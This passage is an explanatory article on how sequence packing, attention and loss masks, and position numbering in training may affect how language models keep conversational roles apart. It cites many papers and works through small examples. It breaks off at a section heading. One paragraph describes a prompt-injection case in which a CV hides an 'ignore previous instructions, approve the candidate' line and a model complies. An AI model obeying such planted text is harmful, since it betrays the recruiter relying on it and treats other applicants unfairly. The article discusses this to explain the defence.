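# How sequence packing and document boundaries affect the way language models learn conversational roles

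## How a conversation becomes training text

Sequence packing is a way of preparing text to train large language models. Models train on sequences of a fixed length, often many thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), and most documents are much shorter. A developer can fill the rest of a sequence with meaningless tokens, which is called padding, or put several documents or conversations in it one after another, which is called packing. Packing wastes less computation, but it puts unrelated texts next to each other, such as a recipe and a court ruling. The developer then has to decide how to mark where the recipe ends and whether the model can use the recipe as context while training on the ruling.

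Chat models also depend on boundaries inside a conversation. A conversation mixes text from the company that runs the product, the person typing, the model itself, and sometimes a web page that the model has fetched. Each of these sources is called a role, and a model that loses track of roles can mistake a stranger's text for an order from its user. It is an open question whether the treatment of boundaries between documents affects how well models learn the boundaries between roles. The answer depends on the exact string of tokens used in training.

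### Tokens, prediction and attention

A tokenizer, a program separate from the model, cuts text into tokens. The Qwen tokenizer, for example, cuts "tokenization" into "token" and "ization", according to *Key Concepts*, the introductory documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models. As a rule of thumb, an English token is three or four characters long. The documentation describes a vocabulary of 151,646 tokens, of which 151,643 stand for pieces of ordinary text. The other three are control tokens, which mark the end of a document, the start of a speaker's turn, and the end of a speaker's turn.

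The model's task is to predict the next token. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that really came next. If the tokens of a sequence are y₁, y₂ and so on, the quantity that training pushes down, the loss, is

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over every position t. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds about 0.7 to the loss, and a token at one in a hundred adds about 4.6.

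Everything to the right of the bar in that formula affects the prediction through attention. At each position, the model computes a weight for every position it may draw on and mixes the information held there in proportion to the weights. Causal attention limits these to the token's own position and earlier ones, since otherwise the model could copy the next token from the input instead of predicting it. This limit depends only on order, so a token two thousand places back is available whether it belongs to the same document or to an unrelated one in the same sequence. *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026), a paper about models of patients' medical records, borrows this point from work on language.

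Developers train a chat model in several stages, starting with pretraining on an enormous body of documents. Qwen's developers pack their documents into long sequences (32,768 tokens for the original Qwen3 models) and put an end-of-text token after each document. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Fine-tuning then trains this model on conversations, so that the most likely continuation of a question becomes an answer.

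Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, recall that in 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 might respond to "What is 1+1?" with "What is 2+2?", a sensible continuation if the text is a worksheet. People got answers by typing "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it, because pretraining had included plenty of dialogue in that style. With ChatGPT, in 2022, software inserted those labels as special markers, so users no longer had to type them. Developers later added roles for the output of tools such as web browsers and for the model's own reasoning, each time to solve an immediate engineering problem.

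### One conversation, token by token

Chat software stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some content. A chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens, turns the list into one text. In an example from Qwen's developers, the system message, which sets the terms of the conversation, is "You are a cat." The user writes "hello", and the assistant answers in character at some length. If the answer is shortened to "Hello there!", the whole text is short enough to count its tokens by hand.

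The text begins with the start-of-turn token, followed by the word "system", a line break, the five tokens of "You are a cat." (including the full stop), the end-of-turn token and another line break. The user's message has the same wrapping, but with the word "user" and the single token "hello" inside. The assistant's turn consists of the start-of-turn token, the word "assistant", a line break, the three tokens of the answer and the end-of-turn token. An end-of-text token follows because the conversation is treated as a document in training, and the document ends here. Of the 24 tokens in total, nine are words or punctuation from the messages and the other fifteen come from the template.

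In this template, the role tag on each message consists of the start-of-turn token and the word after it, such as "user". That word is the same vocabulary entry that appears in web pages and computer code, and only the start-of-turn token before it makes it part of a tag.

Templates vary between models. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the one for Meta's Llama 3, which starts with a token marking the beginning of the text. Each message then consists of the role's name between two tokens, two line breaks, the content and an end-of-turn token. OpenAI's Harmony format, used for its open gpt-oss models, has a developer role as well as a system role. The choice of template is close to arbitrary. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* compares two chat models built from the same base model. Zephyr starts every message with a tag naming the speaker, while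 Mistral's own chat model puts the user's messages between a pair of instruction markers and leaves the assistant's unlabeled. A model learns what its markers mean from examples during fine-tuning, and it performs far worse when given another model's markers.

When someone uses the model, the software sends the text up to and including the opening of the assistant's turn (position 19 in the cat conversation), and the model continues from there. Hugging Face warns that without that three-token opening, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. A developer can also write the first few words of the reply, and the model will continue the reply from there.

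A role tag records the role that the software assigned to a piece of text, and the model cannot independently check it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, notes that the application always sets the role and that developers may send "assistant" messages that no model generated. According to Ye and colleagues, commercial services have some protection against users who type role tags by hand, because the provider's software sanitizes the tags, for instance by breaking them into ordinary tokens.

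Some roles do not have their own turn. In the Qwen3 template, the result of a tool call goes inside a user turn, between tool-response tags, and the model's reasoning goes inside the assistant turn, between separate tags. The text of a fetched web page therefore appears under the user marker, and the model has to rely on the inner tags to distinguish it from a request. The model receives all of this text as one stream of tokens and applies the same computation to it.

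### What the model can attend to and what it learns to predict

Two masks act on this stream during training, and people confuse them easily because both hide something. The attention mask fixes which earlier tokens the model can use when it makes a prediction. The loss mask fixes which predictions count. In the formula above, the attention mask governs what stands to the right of the bar, and the loss mask governs which terms go into the sum:

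L = − Σₜ mₜ log p(yₜ | the earlier tokens that the attention mask allows)

with mₜ equal to 1 for a token that counts and 0 for one that does not.

The widely used fine-tuning tool documented in Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* shifts the sequence by one place, so that each position's target is the next token, and leaves any target labeled −100 out of the loss. Padding always gets that label. An optional setting for conversations also gives it to the system's and the user's messages, so that only the assistant's text counts. Four of the cat conversation's 24 tokens contribute to the loss when that setting is on and the end-of-turn token, from which the model learns to stop, is counted as part of the reply.

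| Token to predict | Positions the model can draw on | Counts toward the loss |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" (position 7) | 1–6 | no |
| "hello" (position 14) | 1–13 | no |
| "Hello" (position 20) | 1–19 | yes |
| end-of-turn token after the reply (position 23) | 1–22 | yes |

The loss excludes the system message, but the message still affects what the model learns because the prediction at position 20 depends on it. The model learns to answer in a way that fits "You are a cat." without being trained to write that sentence.

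Changing the loss mask changes which speaker a model learns to imitate from the same text. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes models that imitate human users and are fine-tuned on the user's side of each conversation. In the cat example, the loss would then count "hello" and ignore the reply, while the token order and the causal rule could stay the same. The loss mask and the attention mask are just as independent in models without causal attention. For the same reason, *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* (2026) specifies them separately for a model that attends both forwards and backwards within a document.

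The difference matters when a second conversation shares the sequence. Suppose the cat conversation comes right after another conversation, whose system message tells the model to speak like a pirate. A loss mask can keep the pirate instruction from being a target, but the model can still attend to it while predicting the cat's reply. To prevent that, the developer needs a boundary mask, an attention mask that lets a token attend only to earlier tokens of its own document or conversation. Without one, the cat's reply comes after two system messages with identical tags, and the model has to learn from the end-of-text token and any other differences between the conversations that the first message no longer applies.

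### Roles, authority and injected text

Wang and colleagues use the term role separation for a model's ability to distinguish messages from each role. A model with good role separation treats text according to its role tag, regardless of the text's content or style. In their example, the system message is "Extract verbs from text" and the user message is "Repeat: Access granted." A correct reply lists the verbs in the user message. A model that replies "Access granted" has mistakenly followed the user message as an instruction instead of analysing it.

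Once the roles are clear, system instructions outrank the user's under the instruction hierarchy, and tool output carries no authority. If the system message in the cat conversation had added "Never drop the act" and the user then asked for a reply in a normal voice, the assistant would keep speaking as a cat. OpenAI's *Model Spec* of October 2025 has more levels. Fixed root rules come first, followed by system messages from OpenAI, developers' instructions, users' instructions, and default guidelines that context can override. Tool messages, quoted text and the assistant's own earlier messages have no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants them some. The edition of October 29, 2026, which OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, has an updated chain of command, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*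 (2026).

A model can fail to follow the instruction hierarchy in two ways that look the same in its output. It may mistake the user's text for the system's, or it may distinguish the two but fail to detect that they conflict. Wang and colleagues restrict their experiments to tasks in which the user's text is never an instruction, so that a failure is clearer evidence that the model confused the roles.

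Prompt injection occurs when a model obeys text from a low-authority source as if it came from a higher one. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model complies. Engineers could fix SQL injection, a similar weakness in databases, because a database handles commands and data separately. David C doubts that prompt injection can ever be fixed as completely, because a language model only predicts the next token and has no separate route for data. The model learns any separation between instructions and data during training.

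### What surrounds a conversation in training

Users never see the rules that decide how training text is put together. A new chat starts a fresh stream, with the system message at or near the beginning and no other conversation before it. The conversations the model learned from, however, may have sat in the middle of a long sequence, after several others.

Developers disagree on how much to separate conversations packed into the same sequence. The fine-tuning in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* packs conversations into sequences of up to 16,384 tokens and lets tokens attend across conversations, though the paper mentions a boundary mask as a workable alternative. *Megrez2 Technical Report* (2025) describes another chat model whose training uses a mask to block attention between packed samples and restarts position numbering with each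 sample. Developers also differ on masking in pretraining. According to *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), DeepSeek-V3's developers packed documents without such a mask, while Llama 3's developers reported that masks had "limited impact" in standard pretraining but became important when they continued training on very long sequences.

In reports like these, packing rules are judged by their effect on efficiency or general performance. Neither measure would necessarily show that a model had become slightly worse at telling a current system message from an expired one, or slightly more likely to follow instructions from text that belongs to someone else. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies packing and measures role separation directly.

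## Packing, boundary masks and position numbers

Training hardware processes many sequences at once and runs best when all of them have the same length. Padding makes the lengths equal but wastes computation, because the hardware does the same arithmetic on the padding as on the text.

Krell, Perez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination*, measured the padding in the Wikipedia data for BERT, an early Google model that learned by filling in missing words. With sequences of 512 tokens, 4.17 billion of the dataset's 8.33 billion tokens were padding, so packing could process the same text in about half the time. In a dataset of single sentences, with sequences of 128 tokens, 89% of the tokens were padding.

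### Three ways to pack

The simplest method, concatenate-and-cut, joins the documents into one stream, with an end-of-text token after each, and cuts the stream into sequences of equal length. Greedy packing takes documents in order of arrival and adds each to the current sequence if it fits. Otherwise, it pads the current sequence and starts another. Best-fit packing sorts the documents from longest to shortest, then puts each one in the sequence with the least free space that can still hold it.

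*Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares concatenate-and-cut with best-fit packing on five documents of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens, with a limit of 8 tokens per sequence. The table labels these documents P, Q, R, S and T, and adds rows for plain padding and greedy packing under the same limit. "P6" means six tokens of P, and a slash marks the end of a sequence.

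| Method | Contents of the sequences | Documents cut | Padding tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One document per sequence | P8 / P6 / Q7 / R5 / S2 / T3 | P | 17 |
| Concatenate-and-cut | P8 / P6 Q2 / Q5 R3 / R2 S2 T3 | P, Q, R | 1 |
| Greedy | P8 / P6 / Q7 / R5 S2 / T3 | P | 9 |
| Best-fit | P8 / Q7 / P6 S2 / R5 T3 | P | 1 |

Document P is longer than a sequence, so every method has to cut it. Concatenate-and-cut also splits Q and R, though each would fit in a single sequence. Greedy packing keeps Q and R whole but needs a fifth sequence, because it doesn't go back to fill gaps in earlier ones. Best-fit packing needs four sequences and cuts only P.

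On the BERT dataset, Krell and colleagues found that greedy packing filled about 78% of the available space with real tokens, while the better of their two algorithms filled 99.7%. Finding the smallest possible number of sequences is a hard mathematical problem. Best-fit packing only approximates the answer, but it comes very close in practice because most documents are short enough to fit into leftover space. When Ding and colleagues packed a web corpus into sequences of 2,048 tokens, concatenate-and-cut produced about 260 million sequences and best-fit packing produced 6,253 more, an increase of 0.0024%. Their program packed a billion documents in three hours on a single processor thread.

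Every packing method splits very long documents. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* reports that *Moby-Dick* is split into 35 fragments when sequences are 8,192 tokens long. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from the company Reflection, describes two further problems with long documents under concatenate-and-cut. One document can dominate several neighboring batches, and if training repeats the data, the cuts fall in the same places each time. Reflection's software moves the cuts at random on every pass and scatters the pieces across the dataset.

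For a conversation, the location of the cut matters more than it does for a novel. Suppose a cut falls just before the assistant's turn in the cat conversation. The reply then opens the next sequence, and the model trains on it without "You are a cat." and without the user's "hello". If the cuts fall at random, a conversation of ℓ tokens in sequences of L tokens (with ℓ no greater than L) has a chance of about

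(ℓ − 1) / L

of ending up in two pieces. For 500 tokens in sequences of 2,048 that is 24%. In sequences of 131,072 tokens, the length that *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives for its fine-tuning, the chance would be only 0.4%, although a few very long conversations would still be at risk.

Developers can also avoid splitting conversations across sequences. *Compass-v3* (2025) describes an e-commerce model for Southeast Asia whose training sequences are padded at the end when the next conversation does not fit. The paper's reason is that incomplete conversations, with their special tokens, distort what the model learns in fine-tuning.

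### The boundary mask

To write the boundary mask as a formula, give each token i in the sequence a document index d(i), equal to 1 for the tokens of the first document, 2 for those of the second, and so on. The mask is then

M(i, j) = 1 if j ≤ i and d(i) = d(j)

M(i, j) = 0 otherwise

and token i may attend to token j only where M(i, j) is 1. The condition j ≤ i is the ordinary causal rule. The condition on d is the only thing that the boundary mask adds.

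Software can apply the mask by changing the attention scores, as Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Pre-training*, do for a model with a more complicated mask. It adds 0 to the score of each allowed pair and minus infinity to the score of each forbidden one. Attention turns the scores s(i, j) into weights by the formula

w(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / Σₖ exp s(i, k)

where the sum runs over all the tokens k in the sequence. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so a forbidden token gets exactly zero weight, and the weights of the allowed tokens still add up to one.

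The example below packs three conversations, A, B and C, with 5, 3 and 4 tokens. Real conversations are longer. Each row is a token that attends, and each column is a token it might attend to.

```
          A A A A A B B B C C C C
  1  A    ■ · · · · · · · · · · ·
  2  A    ■ ■ · · · · · · · · · ·
  3  A    ■ ■ ■ · · · · · · · · ·
  4  A    ■ ■ ■ ■ · · · · · · · ·
  5  A    ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ · · · · · · ·
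  6  B    □ □ □ □ □ ■ · · · · · ·
  7  B    □ □ □ □ □ ■ ■ · · · · ·
  8  B    □ □ □ □ □ ■ ■ ■ · · · ·
  9  C    □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ ■ · · ·
 10  C    □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ ■ ■ · ·
 11  C    □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ ■ ■ ■ ·
 12  C    □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ ■ ■ ■ ■
```

A filled square marks a pair that the boundary mask allows. A hollow square marks a pair allowed only in unmasked packing, and a dot marks a later token, which the causal rule forbids with or without the mask.

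A stretch of n tokens contains n(n + 1)/2 causal pairs. With the boundary mask, the pack has 15 + 6 + 10 = 31 pairs. Without it, the twelve tokens form one stretch with 78 pairs. The additional 47 pairs all connect a token to one in an earlier conversation: 15 from B to A, 20 from C to A and 12 from C to B. Tokens in conversation A can attend to the same tokens in both cases because nothing comes before A.

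Row 9 matters most for roles because it is the first token of conversation C, where the system message would begin in a chat. The mask lets it attend only to itself, as it would when a user opens a new chat. Without the mask, it can also attend to eight tokens from other people's conversations.

In longer sequences, almost all token pairs cross a document boundary. If every document has 1,024 tokens, 87.5% of the pairs in an unmasked sequence of 8,192 tokens cross a boundary, and in a sequence of 131,072 tokens 99.2% do. These figures count the pairs that attention can use. A model may learn to give most of the cross-boundary pairs very little weight, but experiments have to measure how well models learn this.

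*LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes models without a causal rule, which fill in missing tokens using the text on both sides. In the main stage of their training, the mask only requires that both tokens belong to the same document. The small pack would then have 25 + 9 + 16 = 50 allowed pairs out of 144. Without the mask, conversation A could also draw on B and C.

The full grid is large for long sequences, so training software often passes the attention program a list of boundaries instead. For the small pack, the list is 0, 5, 8, 12. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a small Tamil-first model, describes this method. The software splits each packed sequence at its end-of-text tokens and passes on the pieces with their offsets. With the mask, training ran about 2% slower on a single test GPU.

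Reading boundaries off the tokens can go wrong, though. According to *Compass-v3*, developers using Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's training framework, typically put an end-of-sequence token between the turns of a conversation, and the framework built its attention masks from that token. As a result, later turns could not attend to earlier ones. A model trained on the cat conversation with this mask would have learned to produce the reply without access to the system message. Enough training of this kind would probably teach a model to ignore system messages, though that is an inference from how the mask works. Compass-v3's developers fixed the problem by adding a separate end-of-turn token.

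### Restarting or continuous position numbers

Attention on its own takes no account of word order, so the model also needs a position number for each token. In a packed sequence the numbers can run on to the end or restart with each conversation:

```
conversation    A  A  A  A  A  B  B  B  C  C  C  C
continuous      0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11
restarting      0  1  2  3  4  0  1  2  0  1  2  3
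```

Restarting the position numbers at each new conversation makes no difference if the model has a boundary mask and the kind of position encoding that most current models use, even though restarting seems to mark where a conversation begins.

That encoding is rotary position encoding. An attention score is the dot product of two vectors, a query from the token that attends and a key from the token it attends to. Rotary encoding divides each vector into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. It then turns the arrow through an angle proportional to the token's position number. Suppose that in one of these planes the query has length a and direction α, the key has length b and direction β, and each step in position turns an arrow by θ. A query at position m then points in direction α + mθ, and a key at position n points in direction β + nθ. The dot product of two arrows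 is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so this plane contributes

a b cos(α − β + (m − n)θ)

to the score. The position numbers enter only through their difference. Adding a constant c to both leaves the difference as it was, because (m + c) − (n + c) = m − n. Each plane has its own θ, but the same cancellation happens in all of them, and the full score is the sum over the planes.

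A token's weight depends on its own score and on the scores of all the other tokens in the denominator of the weight formula. Under a boundary mask, these tokens all belong to the same conversation, so their positions have all shifted by the same constant. The weights and the layer's output therefore stay the same, and the next layer starts from identical inputs. In the small pack, continuous numbering adds 5 to the restarting position numbers in conversation B and 8 to those in conversation C. The last token of B is two places from the first either way (7 − 5 or 2 − 0). *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* relies on this result and numbers tokens continuously across the whole sequence.

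The constant has to apply to the whole document. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) inserts a short reflection, opened by an assistant token, into the middle of some pretraining documents. The rest of the document is meant to train as if the reflection were absent. Blocking attention to the reflection is not enough, because the reflection would still raise the position numbers of only the tokens after it, putting them further from the tokens before it. The paper therefore also gives the later tokens the position numbers they would have had without the reflection.

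### When the numbering matters

If position numbers restart with each conversation and there is no boundary mask, the second tokens of A and B appear to be at distance zero from the second token of C, because all three have number 1. The last token of A, with number 4, appears to come three places after C's second token. If the pirate conversation comes before the cat conversation and their system messages have the same length, the two instructions have the same position numbers, so distance cannot show which one is current. Continuous numbers at least place the pirate instruction further away. Developers seem to avoid restarting the numbers without a mask. Reflection, for example, restarts them in Beam's pretraining and also uses a boundary mask.

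Absolute position encodings are another exception. BERT learns a separate vector for each position number and adds it to the token's embedding, so the same token enters the model differently at position 5 than at position 0. Krell and colleagues therefore restart the numbers for each text in a pack, giving 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 for a text of two tokens followed by one of three. If a model with this kind of encoding were trained with numbers that continued across the pack, a system message would be at position 0 only in the first conversation of each pack, although that is where it appears when the model is used.

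The cancellation in the rotary formula also assumes exact arithmetic. *When Precision Meets Position* (2024) reports that it fails in BFloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, which keeps fewer than three significant decimal digits. The rounding error in each rotated vector depends on its actual angle, so two rotations that should cancel leave a small remainder. The problem is worst in long sequences, and the first token contributes most to it. Restarting the position numbers improved the models' performance on long texts, which would not be expected if the arithmetic were exact. The paper proposes a compromise in which every document can attend to one shared first token, always with the first position number, and to nothing else outside itself. If token 1 were the shared token in the small pack, the seven tokens of B and C would each gain one pair, for a total of 38.

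### Leaks that the attention mask does not stop

In an ordinary transformer, the architecture behind most language models, only attention moves information between tokens. The other layers work on each token separately. Krell and colleagues conclude that with the right mask and position numbers, and the same averaging of the loss, training on packed texts is mathematically equivalent to training on separate ones. When this equivalence holds, the other texts in the pack don't affect what the model computes for a conversation, so packing cannot teach the model to confuse one system message with another.

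Some newer models do not meet the condition. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for images and text whose attention blocks include short convolutions along the sequence. These convolutions mix each token with a few tokens just before it, regardless of the attention mask, so the end of one example can leak into the start of the next. The developers prevent this by adding padding before every example in the pack.

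Such a leak would reach only a few tokens, but in a chat these can include role tags. For example, a convolution that spans four tokens would mix the end of the previous conversation into the first three tokens of the next, which in the cat conversation include the system message's role tag. Nobody appears to have tested whether this harms role separation.

Recurrent layers can carry information much further. They pass a running summary, or state, from each token to the next, and unless the software resets this state at the boundary, it carries over from one conversation into the next. *Teach with Blinks* (2026) measured this effect in training that used Qwen3.5, which has recurrent layers. It compared the probabilities that the model assigned to tokens in the training software with those from the software that generates its text. The two should agree. The median divergence, which is zero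 for identical predictions, was 0.12 without the reset and 0.005 with it. This is the clearest available measurement of how a leak changes a model's predictions, but it covers predictions in general and doesn't isolate the effect on roles.

The loss also links adjacent conversations, even with a boundary mask. The model predicts each token from the position before it, so it predicts the first token of conversation B at the last token of A, where it can attend to all of A. The mask allows this because the attention is only between tokens of A. The *Beam Model Technical Report* removes this link by leaving the first token of each new document out of the loss. In fine-tuning on chats, the link is probably harmless, because a conversation in a template like Qwen's always opens with the same start-of-turn token.

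### What developers report

OpenAI trained GPT-3 without a boundary mask. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) says the company packed documents into sequences of 2,048 tokens and separated them with an end-of-text token. The paper argues that special masking is unnecessary because this token gives the model enough information to infer that the text on either side is unrelated. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) reports that unmasked packing was still standard for pretraining.

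Meta departed from this practice with Llama 3, using a boundary mask that proved important mainly on very long sequences. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training moved from sequences of about 8,000 tokens to about 128,000. Longer sequences contain more pairs of tokens from different documents, which may partly explain why the mask mattered more. Rounding errors in rotary encoding may also contribute, but the paper does not separate the two effects. It also reports that the mask leaves some processors with more work than others.

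The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that DeepSeek packed the model's 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining text by a method inspired by Ding and colleagues, without masking between documents. In fine-tuning, on 1.5 million examples, it again packed several examples into each sequence but used a mask to keep them "isolated and mutually invisible". DeepSeek-V3 therefore learned its chat template with masking, so any effect of unmasked packing on how it handles roles would have to come from pretraining and persist through fine-tuning.

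More recent reports tend to mask from the start. Bie and colleagues apply a document mask throughout the training that converts ordinary models into the LLaDA2.0 models, the larger of which has 100 billion parameters. They rate the mask above the other techniques they tried. Reflection uses a boundary mask in Beam's pretraining and packs documents by concatenate-and-cut into sequences of about 16,000 tokens. In the next stage, which trains on more specialized material and longer sequences, it keeps the mask but switches to a form of best-fit packing that leaves documents whole and discards those that are too long. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* still follows the older practice, packing its web documents with ordinary causal attention and continuous position numbers.

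Smaller developers often use their software's default settings. PyTorch's *Sample packing*, a guide to the fine-tuning library torchtune, explains that packing is off unless the user turns it on. The library then packs greedily and automatically adds the boundary mask and position numbers relative to each example. A torchtune user would have to make a deliberate effort to fine-tune on unmasked packs.

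NVIDIA's *Packed Sequences*, in its Megatron Bridge documentation, presents packing as a fine-tuning option that preserves the boundaries between examples for attention. It advises against using it for standard pretraining, which already concatenates documents, and gives no default for masking in pretraining. It also warns that changing the pack length can change which examples share a pack and where the software truncates them, even if each training step has the same number of tokens. If the mask works, sharing a pack with different examples should not matter, but the change in truncation still can.

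Most developers of closed models do not disclose how they pack conversations, whether they mask the boundaries or how they number positions. GPT-3 was also a closed model, but one paragraph in an appendix describes its packing. Without at least that much detail about a current closed model, nobody outside the company can tell whether it learned to follow system messages from one conversation at a time or while it could also attend to several others in the same sequence.

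## What models learn when unrelated documents share a sequence

When OpenAI left the boundary mask out of GPT-3, it assumed the model would learn from the end-of-text token to ignore the text before it. Researchers have since tested that assumption by training the same model with and without the mask. In most comparisons, the model trained with the mask did better, but the benefit ranged from large to barely measurable.

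### The same text, packed four ways

Nearly all later work on the subject cites *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*. For this study, researchers trained eight models with 1.3 billion parameters each, four on sequences of 2,048 tokens and four on sequences of 8,192. All eight learned from the same 150 billion tokens of web pages, code, books and other text.

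At each length, three models had no boundary mask and differed only in which documents shared a sequence. Random packing could put any document next to any other. Same-source packing grouped documents by source, such as code or Wikipedia. Retrieval-based packing chose each document for its similarity to the previous one, measured by BM25, a search-engine score based on shared words. The fourth model had the mask, so it made no difference which documents shared a sequence.

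The table reports perplexity and in-context accuracy. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token on unseen text. A perplexity of 9 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens, so lower is better. In-context accuracy is the average score on seven classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, with solved examples in the prompt. The prompts held 20 examples for models with shorter context windows and 48 for those with longer ones.

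| Training | Perplexity, 2,048 | Perplexity, 8,192 | In-context accuracy, 2,048 | In-context accuracy, 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random packing | 9.17 | 9.07 | 63.5% | 62.4% |
| Same-source packing | 8.83 | 8.85 | 65.0% | 66.0% |
| Retrieval-based packing | 8.55 | 8.29 | 70.9% | 69.5% |
| Boundary mask | 8.41 | 8.08 | 70.5% | 71.2% |

The mask gave the best perplexity at both lengths, and its advantage over random packing was larger in the longer sequences, which hold more unrelated text. It also helped models answer factual questions from memory. At 8,192 tokens, the masked model answered 11.0% correctly and the random-packing model 8.0%.

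The accuracy figures are noisy. On film reviews, the score of the random-packing model with the shorter context had a standard deviation of about 14 points across different choices of prompt examples. At 8,192 tokens, random packing even beat the mask on that task, 76% to 72%.

The perplexity figures have a different weakness. The test presented each document with no preceding text, which is how a masked model always trains. An unmasked model trains this way only on the first document in each sequence. The training documents averaged about 1,075 tokens, so a sequence of 8,192 tokens held seven or eight of them. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the unmasked models' limited training on documents with no preceding text. That would still be a handicap for a chat model, because a new chat also has no preceding text.

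### Attention to the wrong document

The same researchers checked directly whether their models ignored unrelated text. They took 256 tokens of one document, added an end-of-text token and a second document chosen at random, and recorded where the second document's tokens directed their attention. For the token at position p of the second document, the paper defines the distraction proportion at layer l as

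D(l, p) = Σᵢ a(l, p, i), for i from 1 to 256

where a(l, p, i) is the attention weight on token i of the first document. D is therefore the share of the token's attention that goes to the wrong document. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* reports averages over all layers and 4,096 pairs of documents. D fell as the second document went on, but in the unmasked models it was still between 45% and 52% at the 256th token.

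A model that spread its attention evenly over everything available would have a distraction proportion of

256 / (256 + p)

which is 89% at the 32nd token and 50% at the 256th. The paper describes its models as much better than this baseline. By the 256th token, however, the baseline lies inside the range that the paper measured, as if the models no longer favored their own document at all.

That reading is probably too harsh, because the sum starts at i = 1. The first token of a sequence is often an attention sink, a token that receives much of the attention whatever its content. In this test it belongs to the unrelated document, so everything it receives counts as distraction. If the sink takes a share s of the attention, the unrelated document's share of what remains is

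(D − s) / (1 − s)

Suppose, for illustration, that D is 50% and the first token, which acts as the sink, takes 30% of all attention. The rest of the unrelated document then gets 29% of the remaining attention, and the current document gets 71%. The paper doesn't report the first token's share, so the published results aren't enough to correct the 45–52% figure.

Comparing the models with each other is safer. Among the unmasked models, the retrieval-packed one had the lowest distraction. The masked model's distraction was lower still when the researchers separated the documents with a line break, which they used because masked models never see an end-of-text token in the middle of their context. The masked model cannot have learned to ignore unrelated documents by practice, since masking hid them during training. Perhaps it learned to rely on nearby text because it had little else to use.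 A weaker attention sink in the masked model could also produce the same result.

*Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* reports that attention also leaks across boundaries in models of hospital records, where tokens just after the start of a new patient's record put substantial attention on the previous patients. Masking this attention raised the average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, only from 0.420 to 0.430 when the model predicted events such as deaths and intensive-care admissions. The standard deviations across five training runs of each kind were 0.017 and 0.015, so the difference could be chance. A model can evidently put a lot of attention on unrelated text without its predictions getting much worse.

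### Smaller gains in larger models

Ding and colleagues, who developed best-fit packing, also tested the boundary mask on its own. They trained two models with 13 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, both with concatenate-and-cut, and used the mask for one of them. The masked model had slightly lower perplexity (9.53 versus 9.64) and scored higher on reading comprehension (47.9% versus 46.7%) and common-sense questions (64.8% versus 64.4%). It did worse on summarization, scoring 11.79 versus 12.16 on a measure of the word pairs a summary shares with a reference. Ding and colleagues don't explain the lower summarization score, and it may be noise, since they trained only one model of each kind.

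The appendix to *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* adds a third comparison, between a smaller pair of models. Their gain in perplexity is much smaller than the one in the first table. It is fairer to compare their gain with the result for same-source packing, because all of their text came from one web corpus. All three comparisons used sequences of 2,048 tokens.

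| Parameters | Training tokens | Perplexity without mask | Perplexity with mask | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 13 billion | 14.24 | 12.44 | 12.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 150 billion | 8.83 | 8.41 | 4.8% |
| 13 billion | 500 billion | 9.64 | 9.53 | 1.1% |

The test texts differ between rows, and model size grows together with the amount of training, so the table cannot separate the effects of size and training. Still, the trend fits the report from Llama 3's developers, who trained much larger models on far more text and saw little effect from the mask at ordinary lengths. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was roughly right about GPT-3. With enough training, a model learns to discount what comes before an end-of-text token, so the mask makes less difference. Experiments with small models and short training runs, which are all most researchers can afford, would therefore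 exaggerate the mask's value.

*KORMo* (2025), a report on a Korean–English model, describes tests at a scale between those in the first two rows. The test models had 1.33 billion parameters and were trained on 60 billion tokens of English web text. The mask raised the average of nine benchmark scores from 43.38% to 44.48%. All nine scores improved, which makes chance alone a less likely explanation, but each version was trained only once and five of the gains were under one point. In the same tests, changing how the model normalizes its internal values changed the average by about twice as much.

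Small gains like these have been enough for developers to adopt the mask because it slows training only slightly, by 4% in the 1.3-billion-parameter experiments. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, the announcement of a small multilingual model, cites that study as its precedent for masking.

### Less noise or shorter contexts

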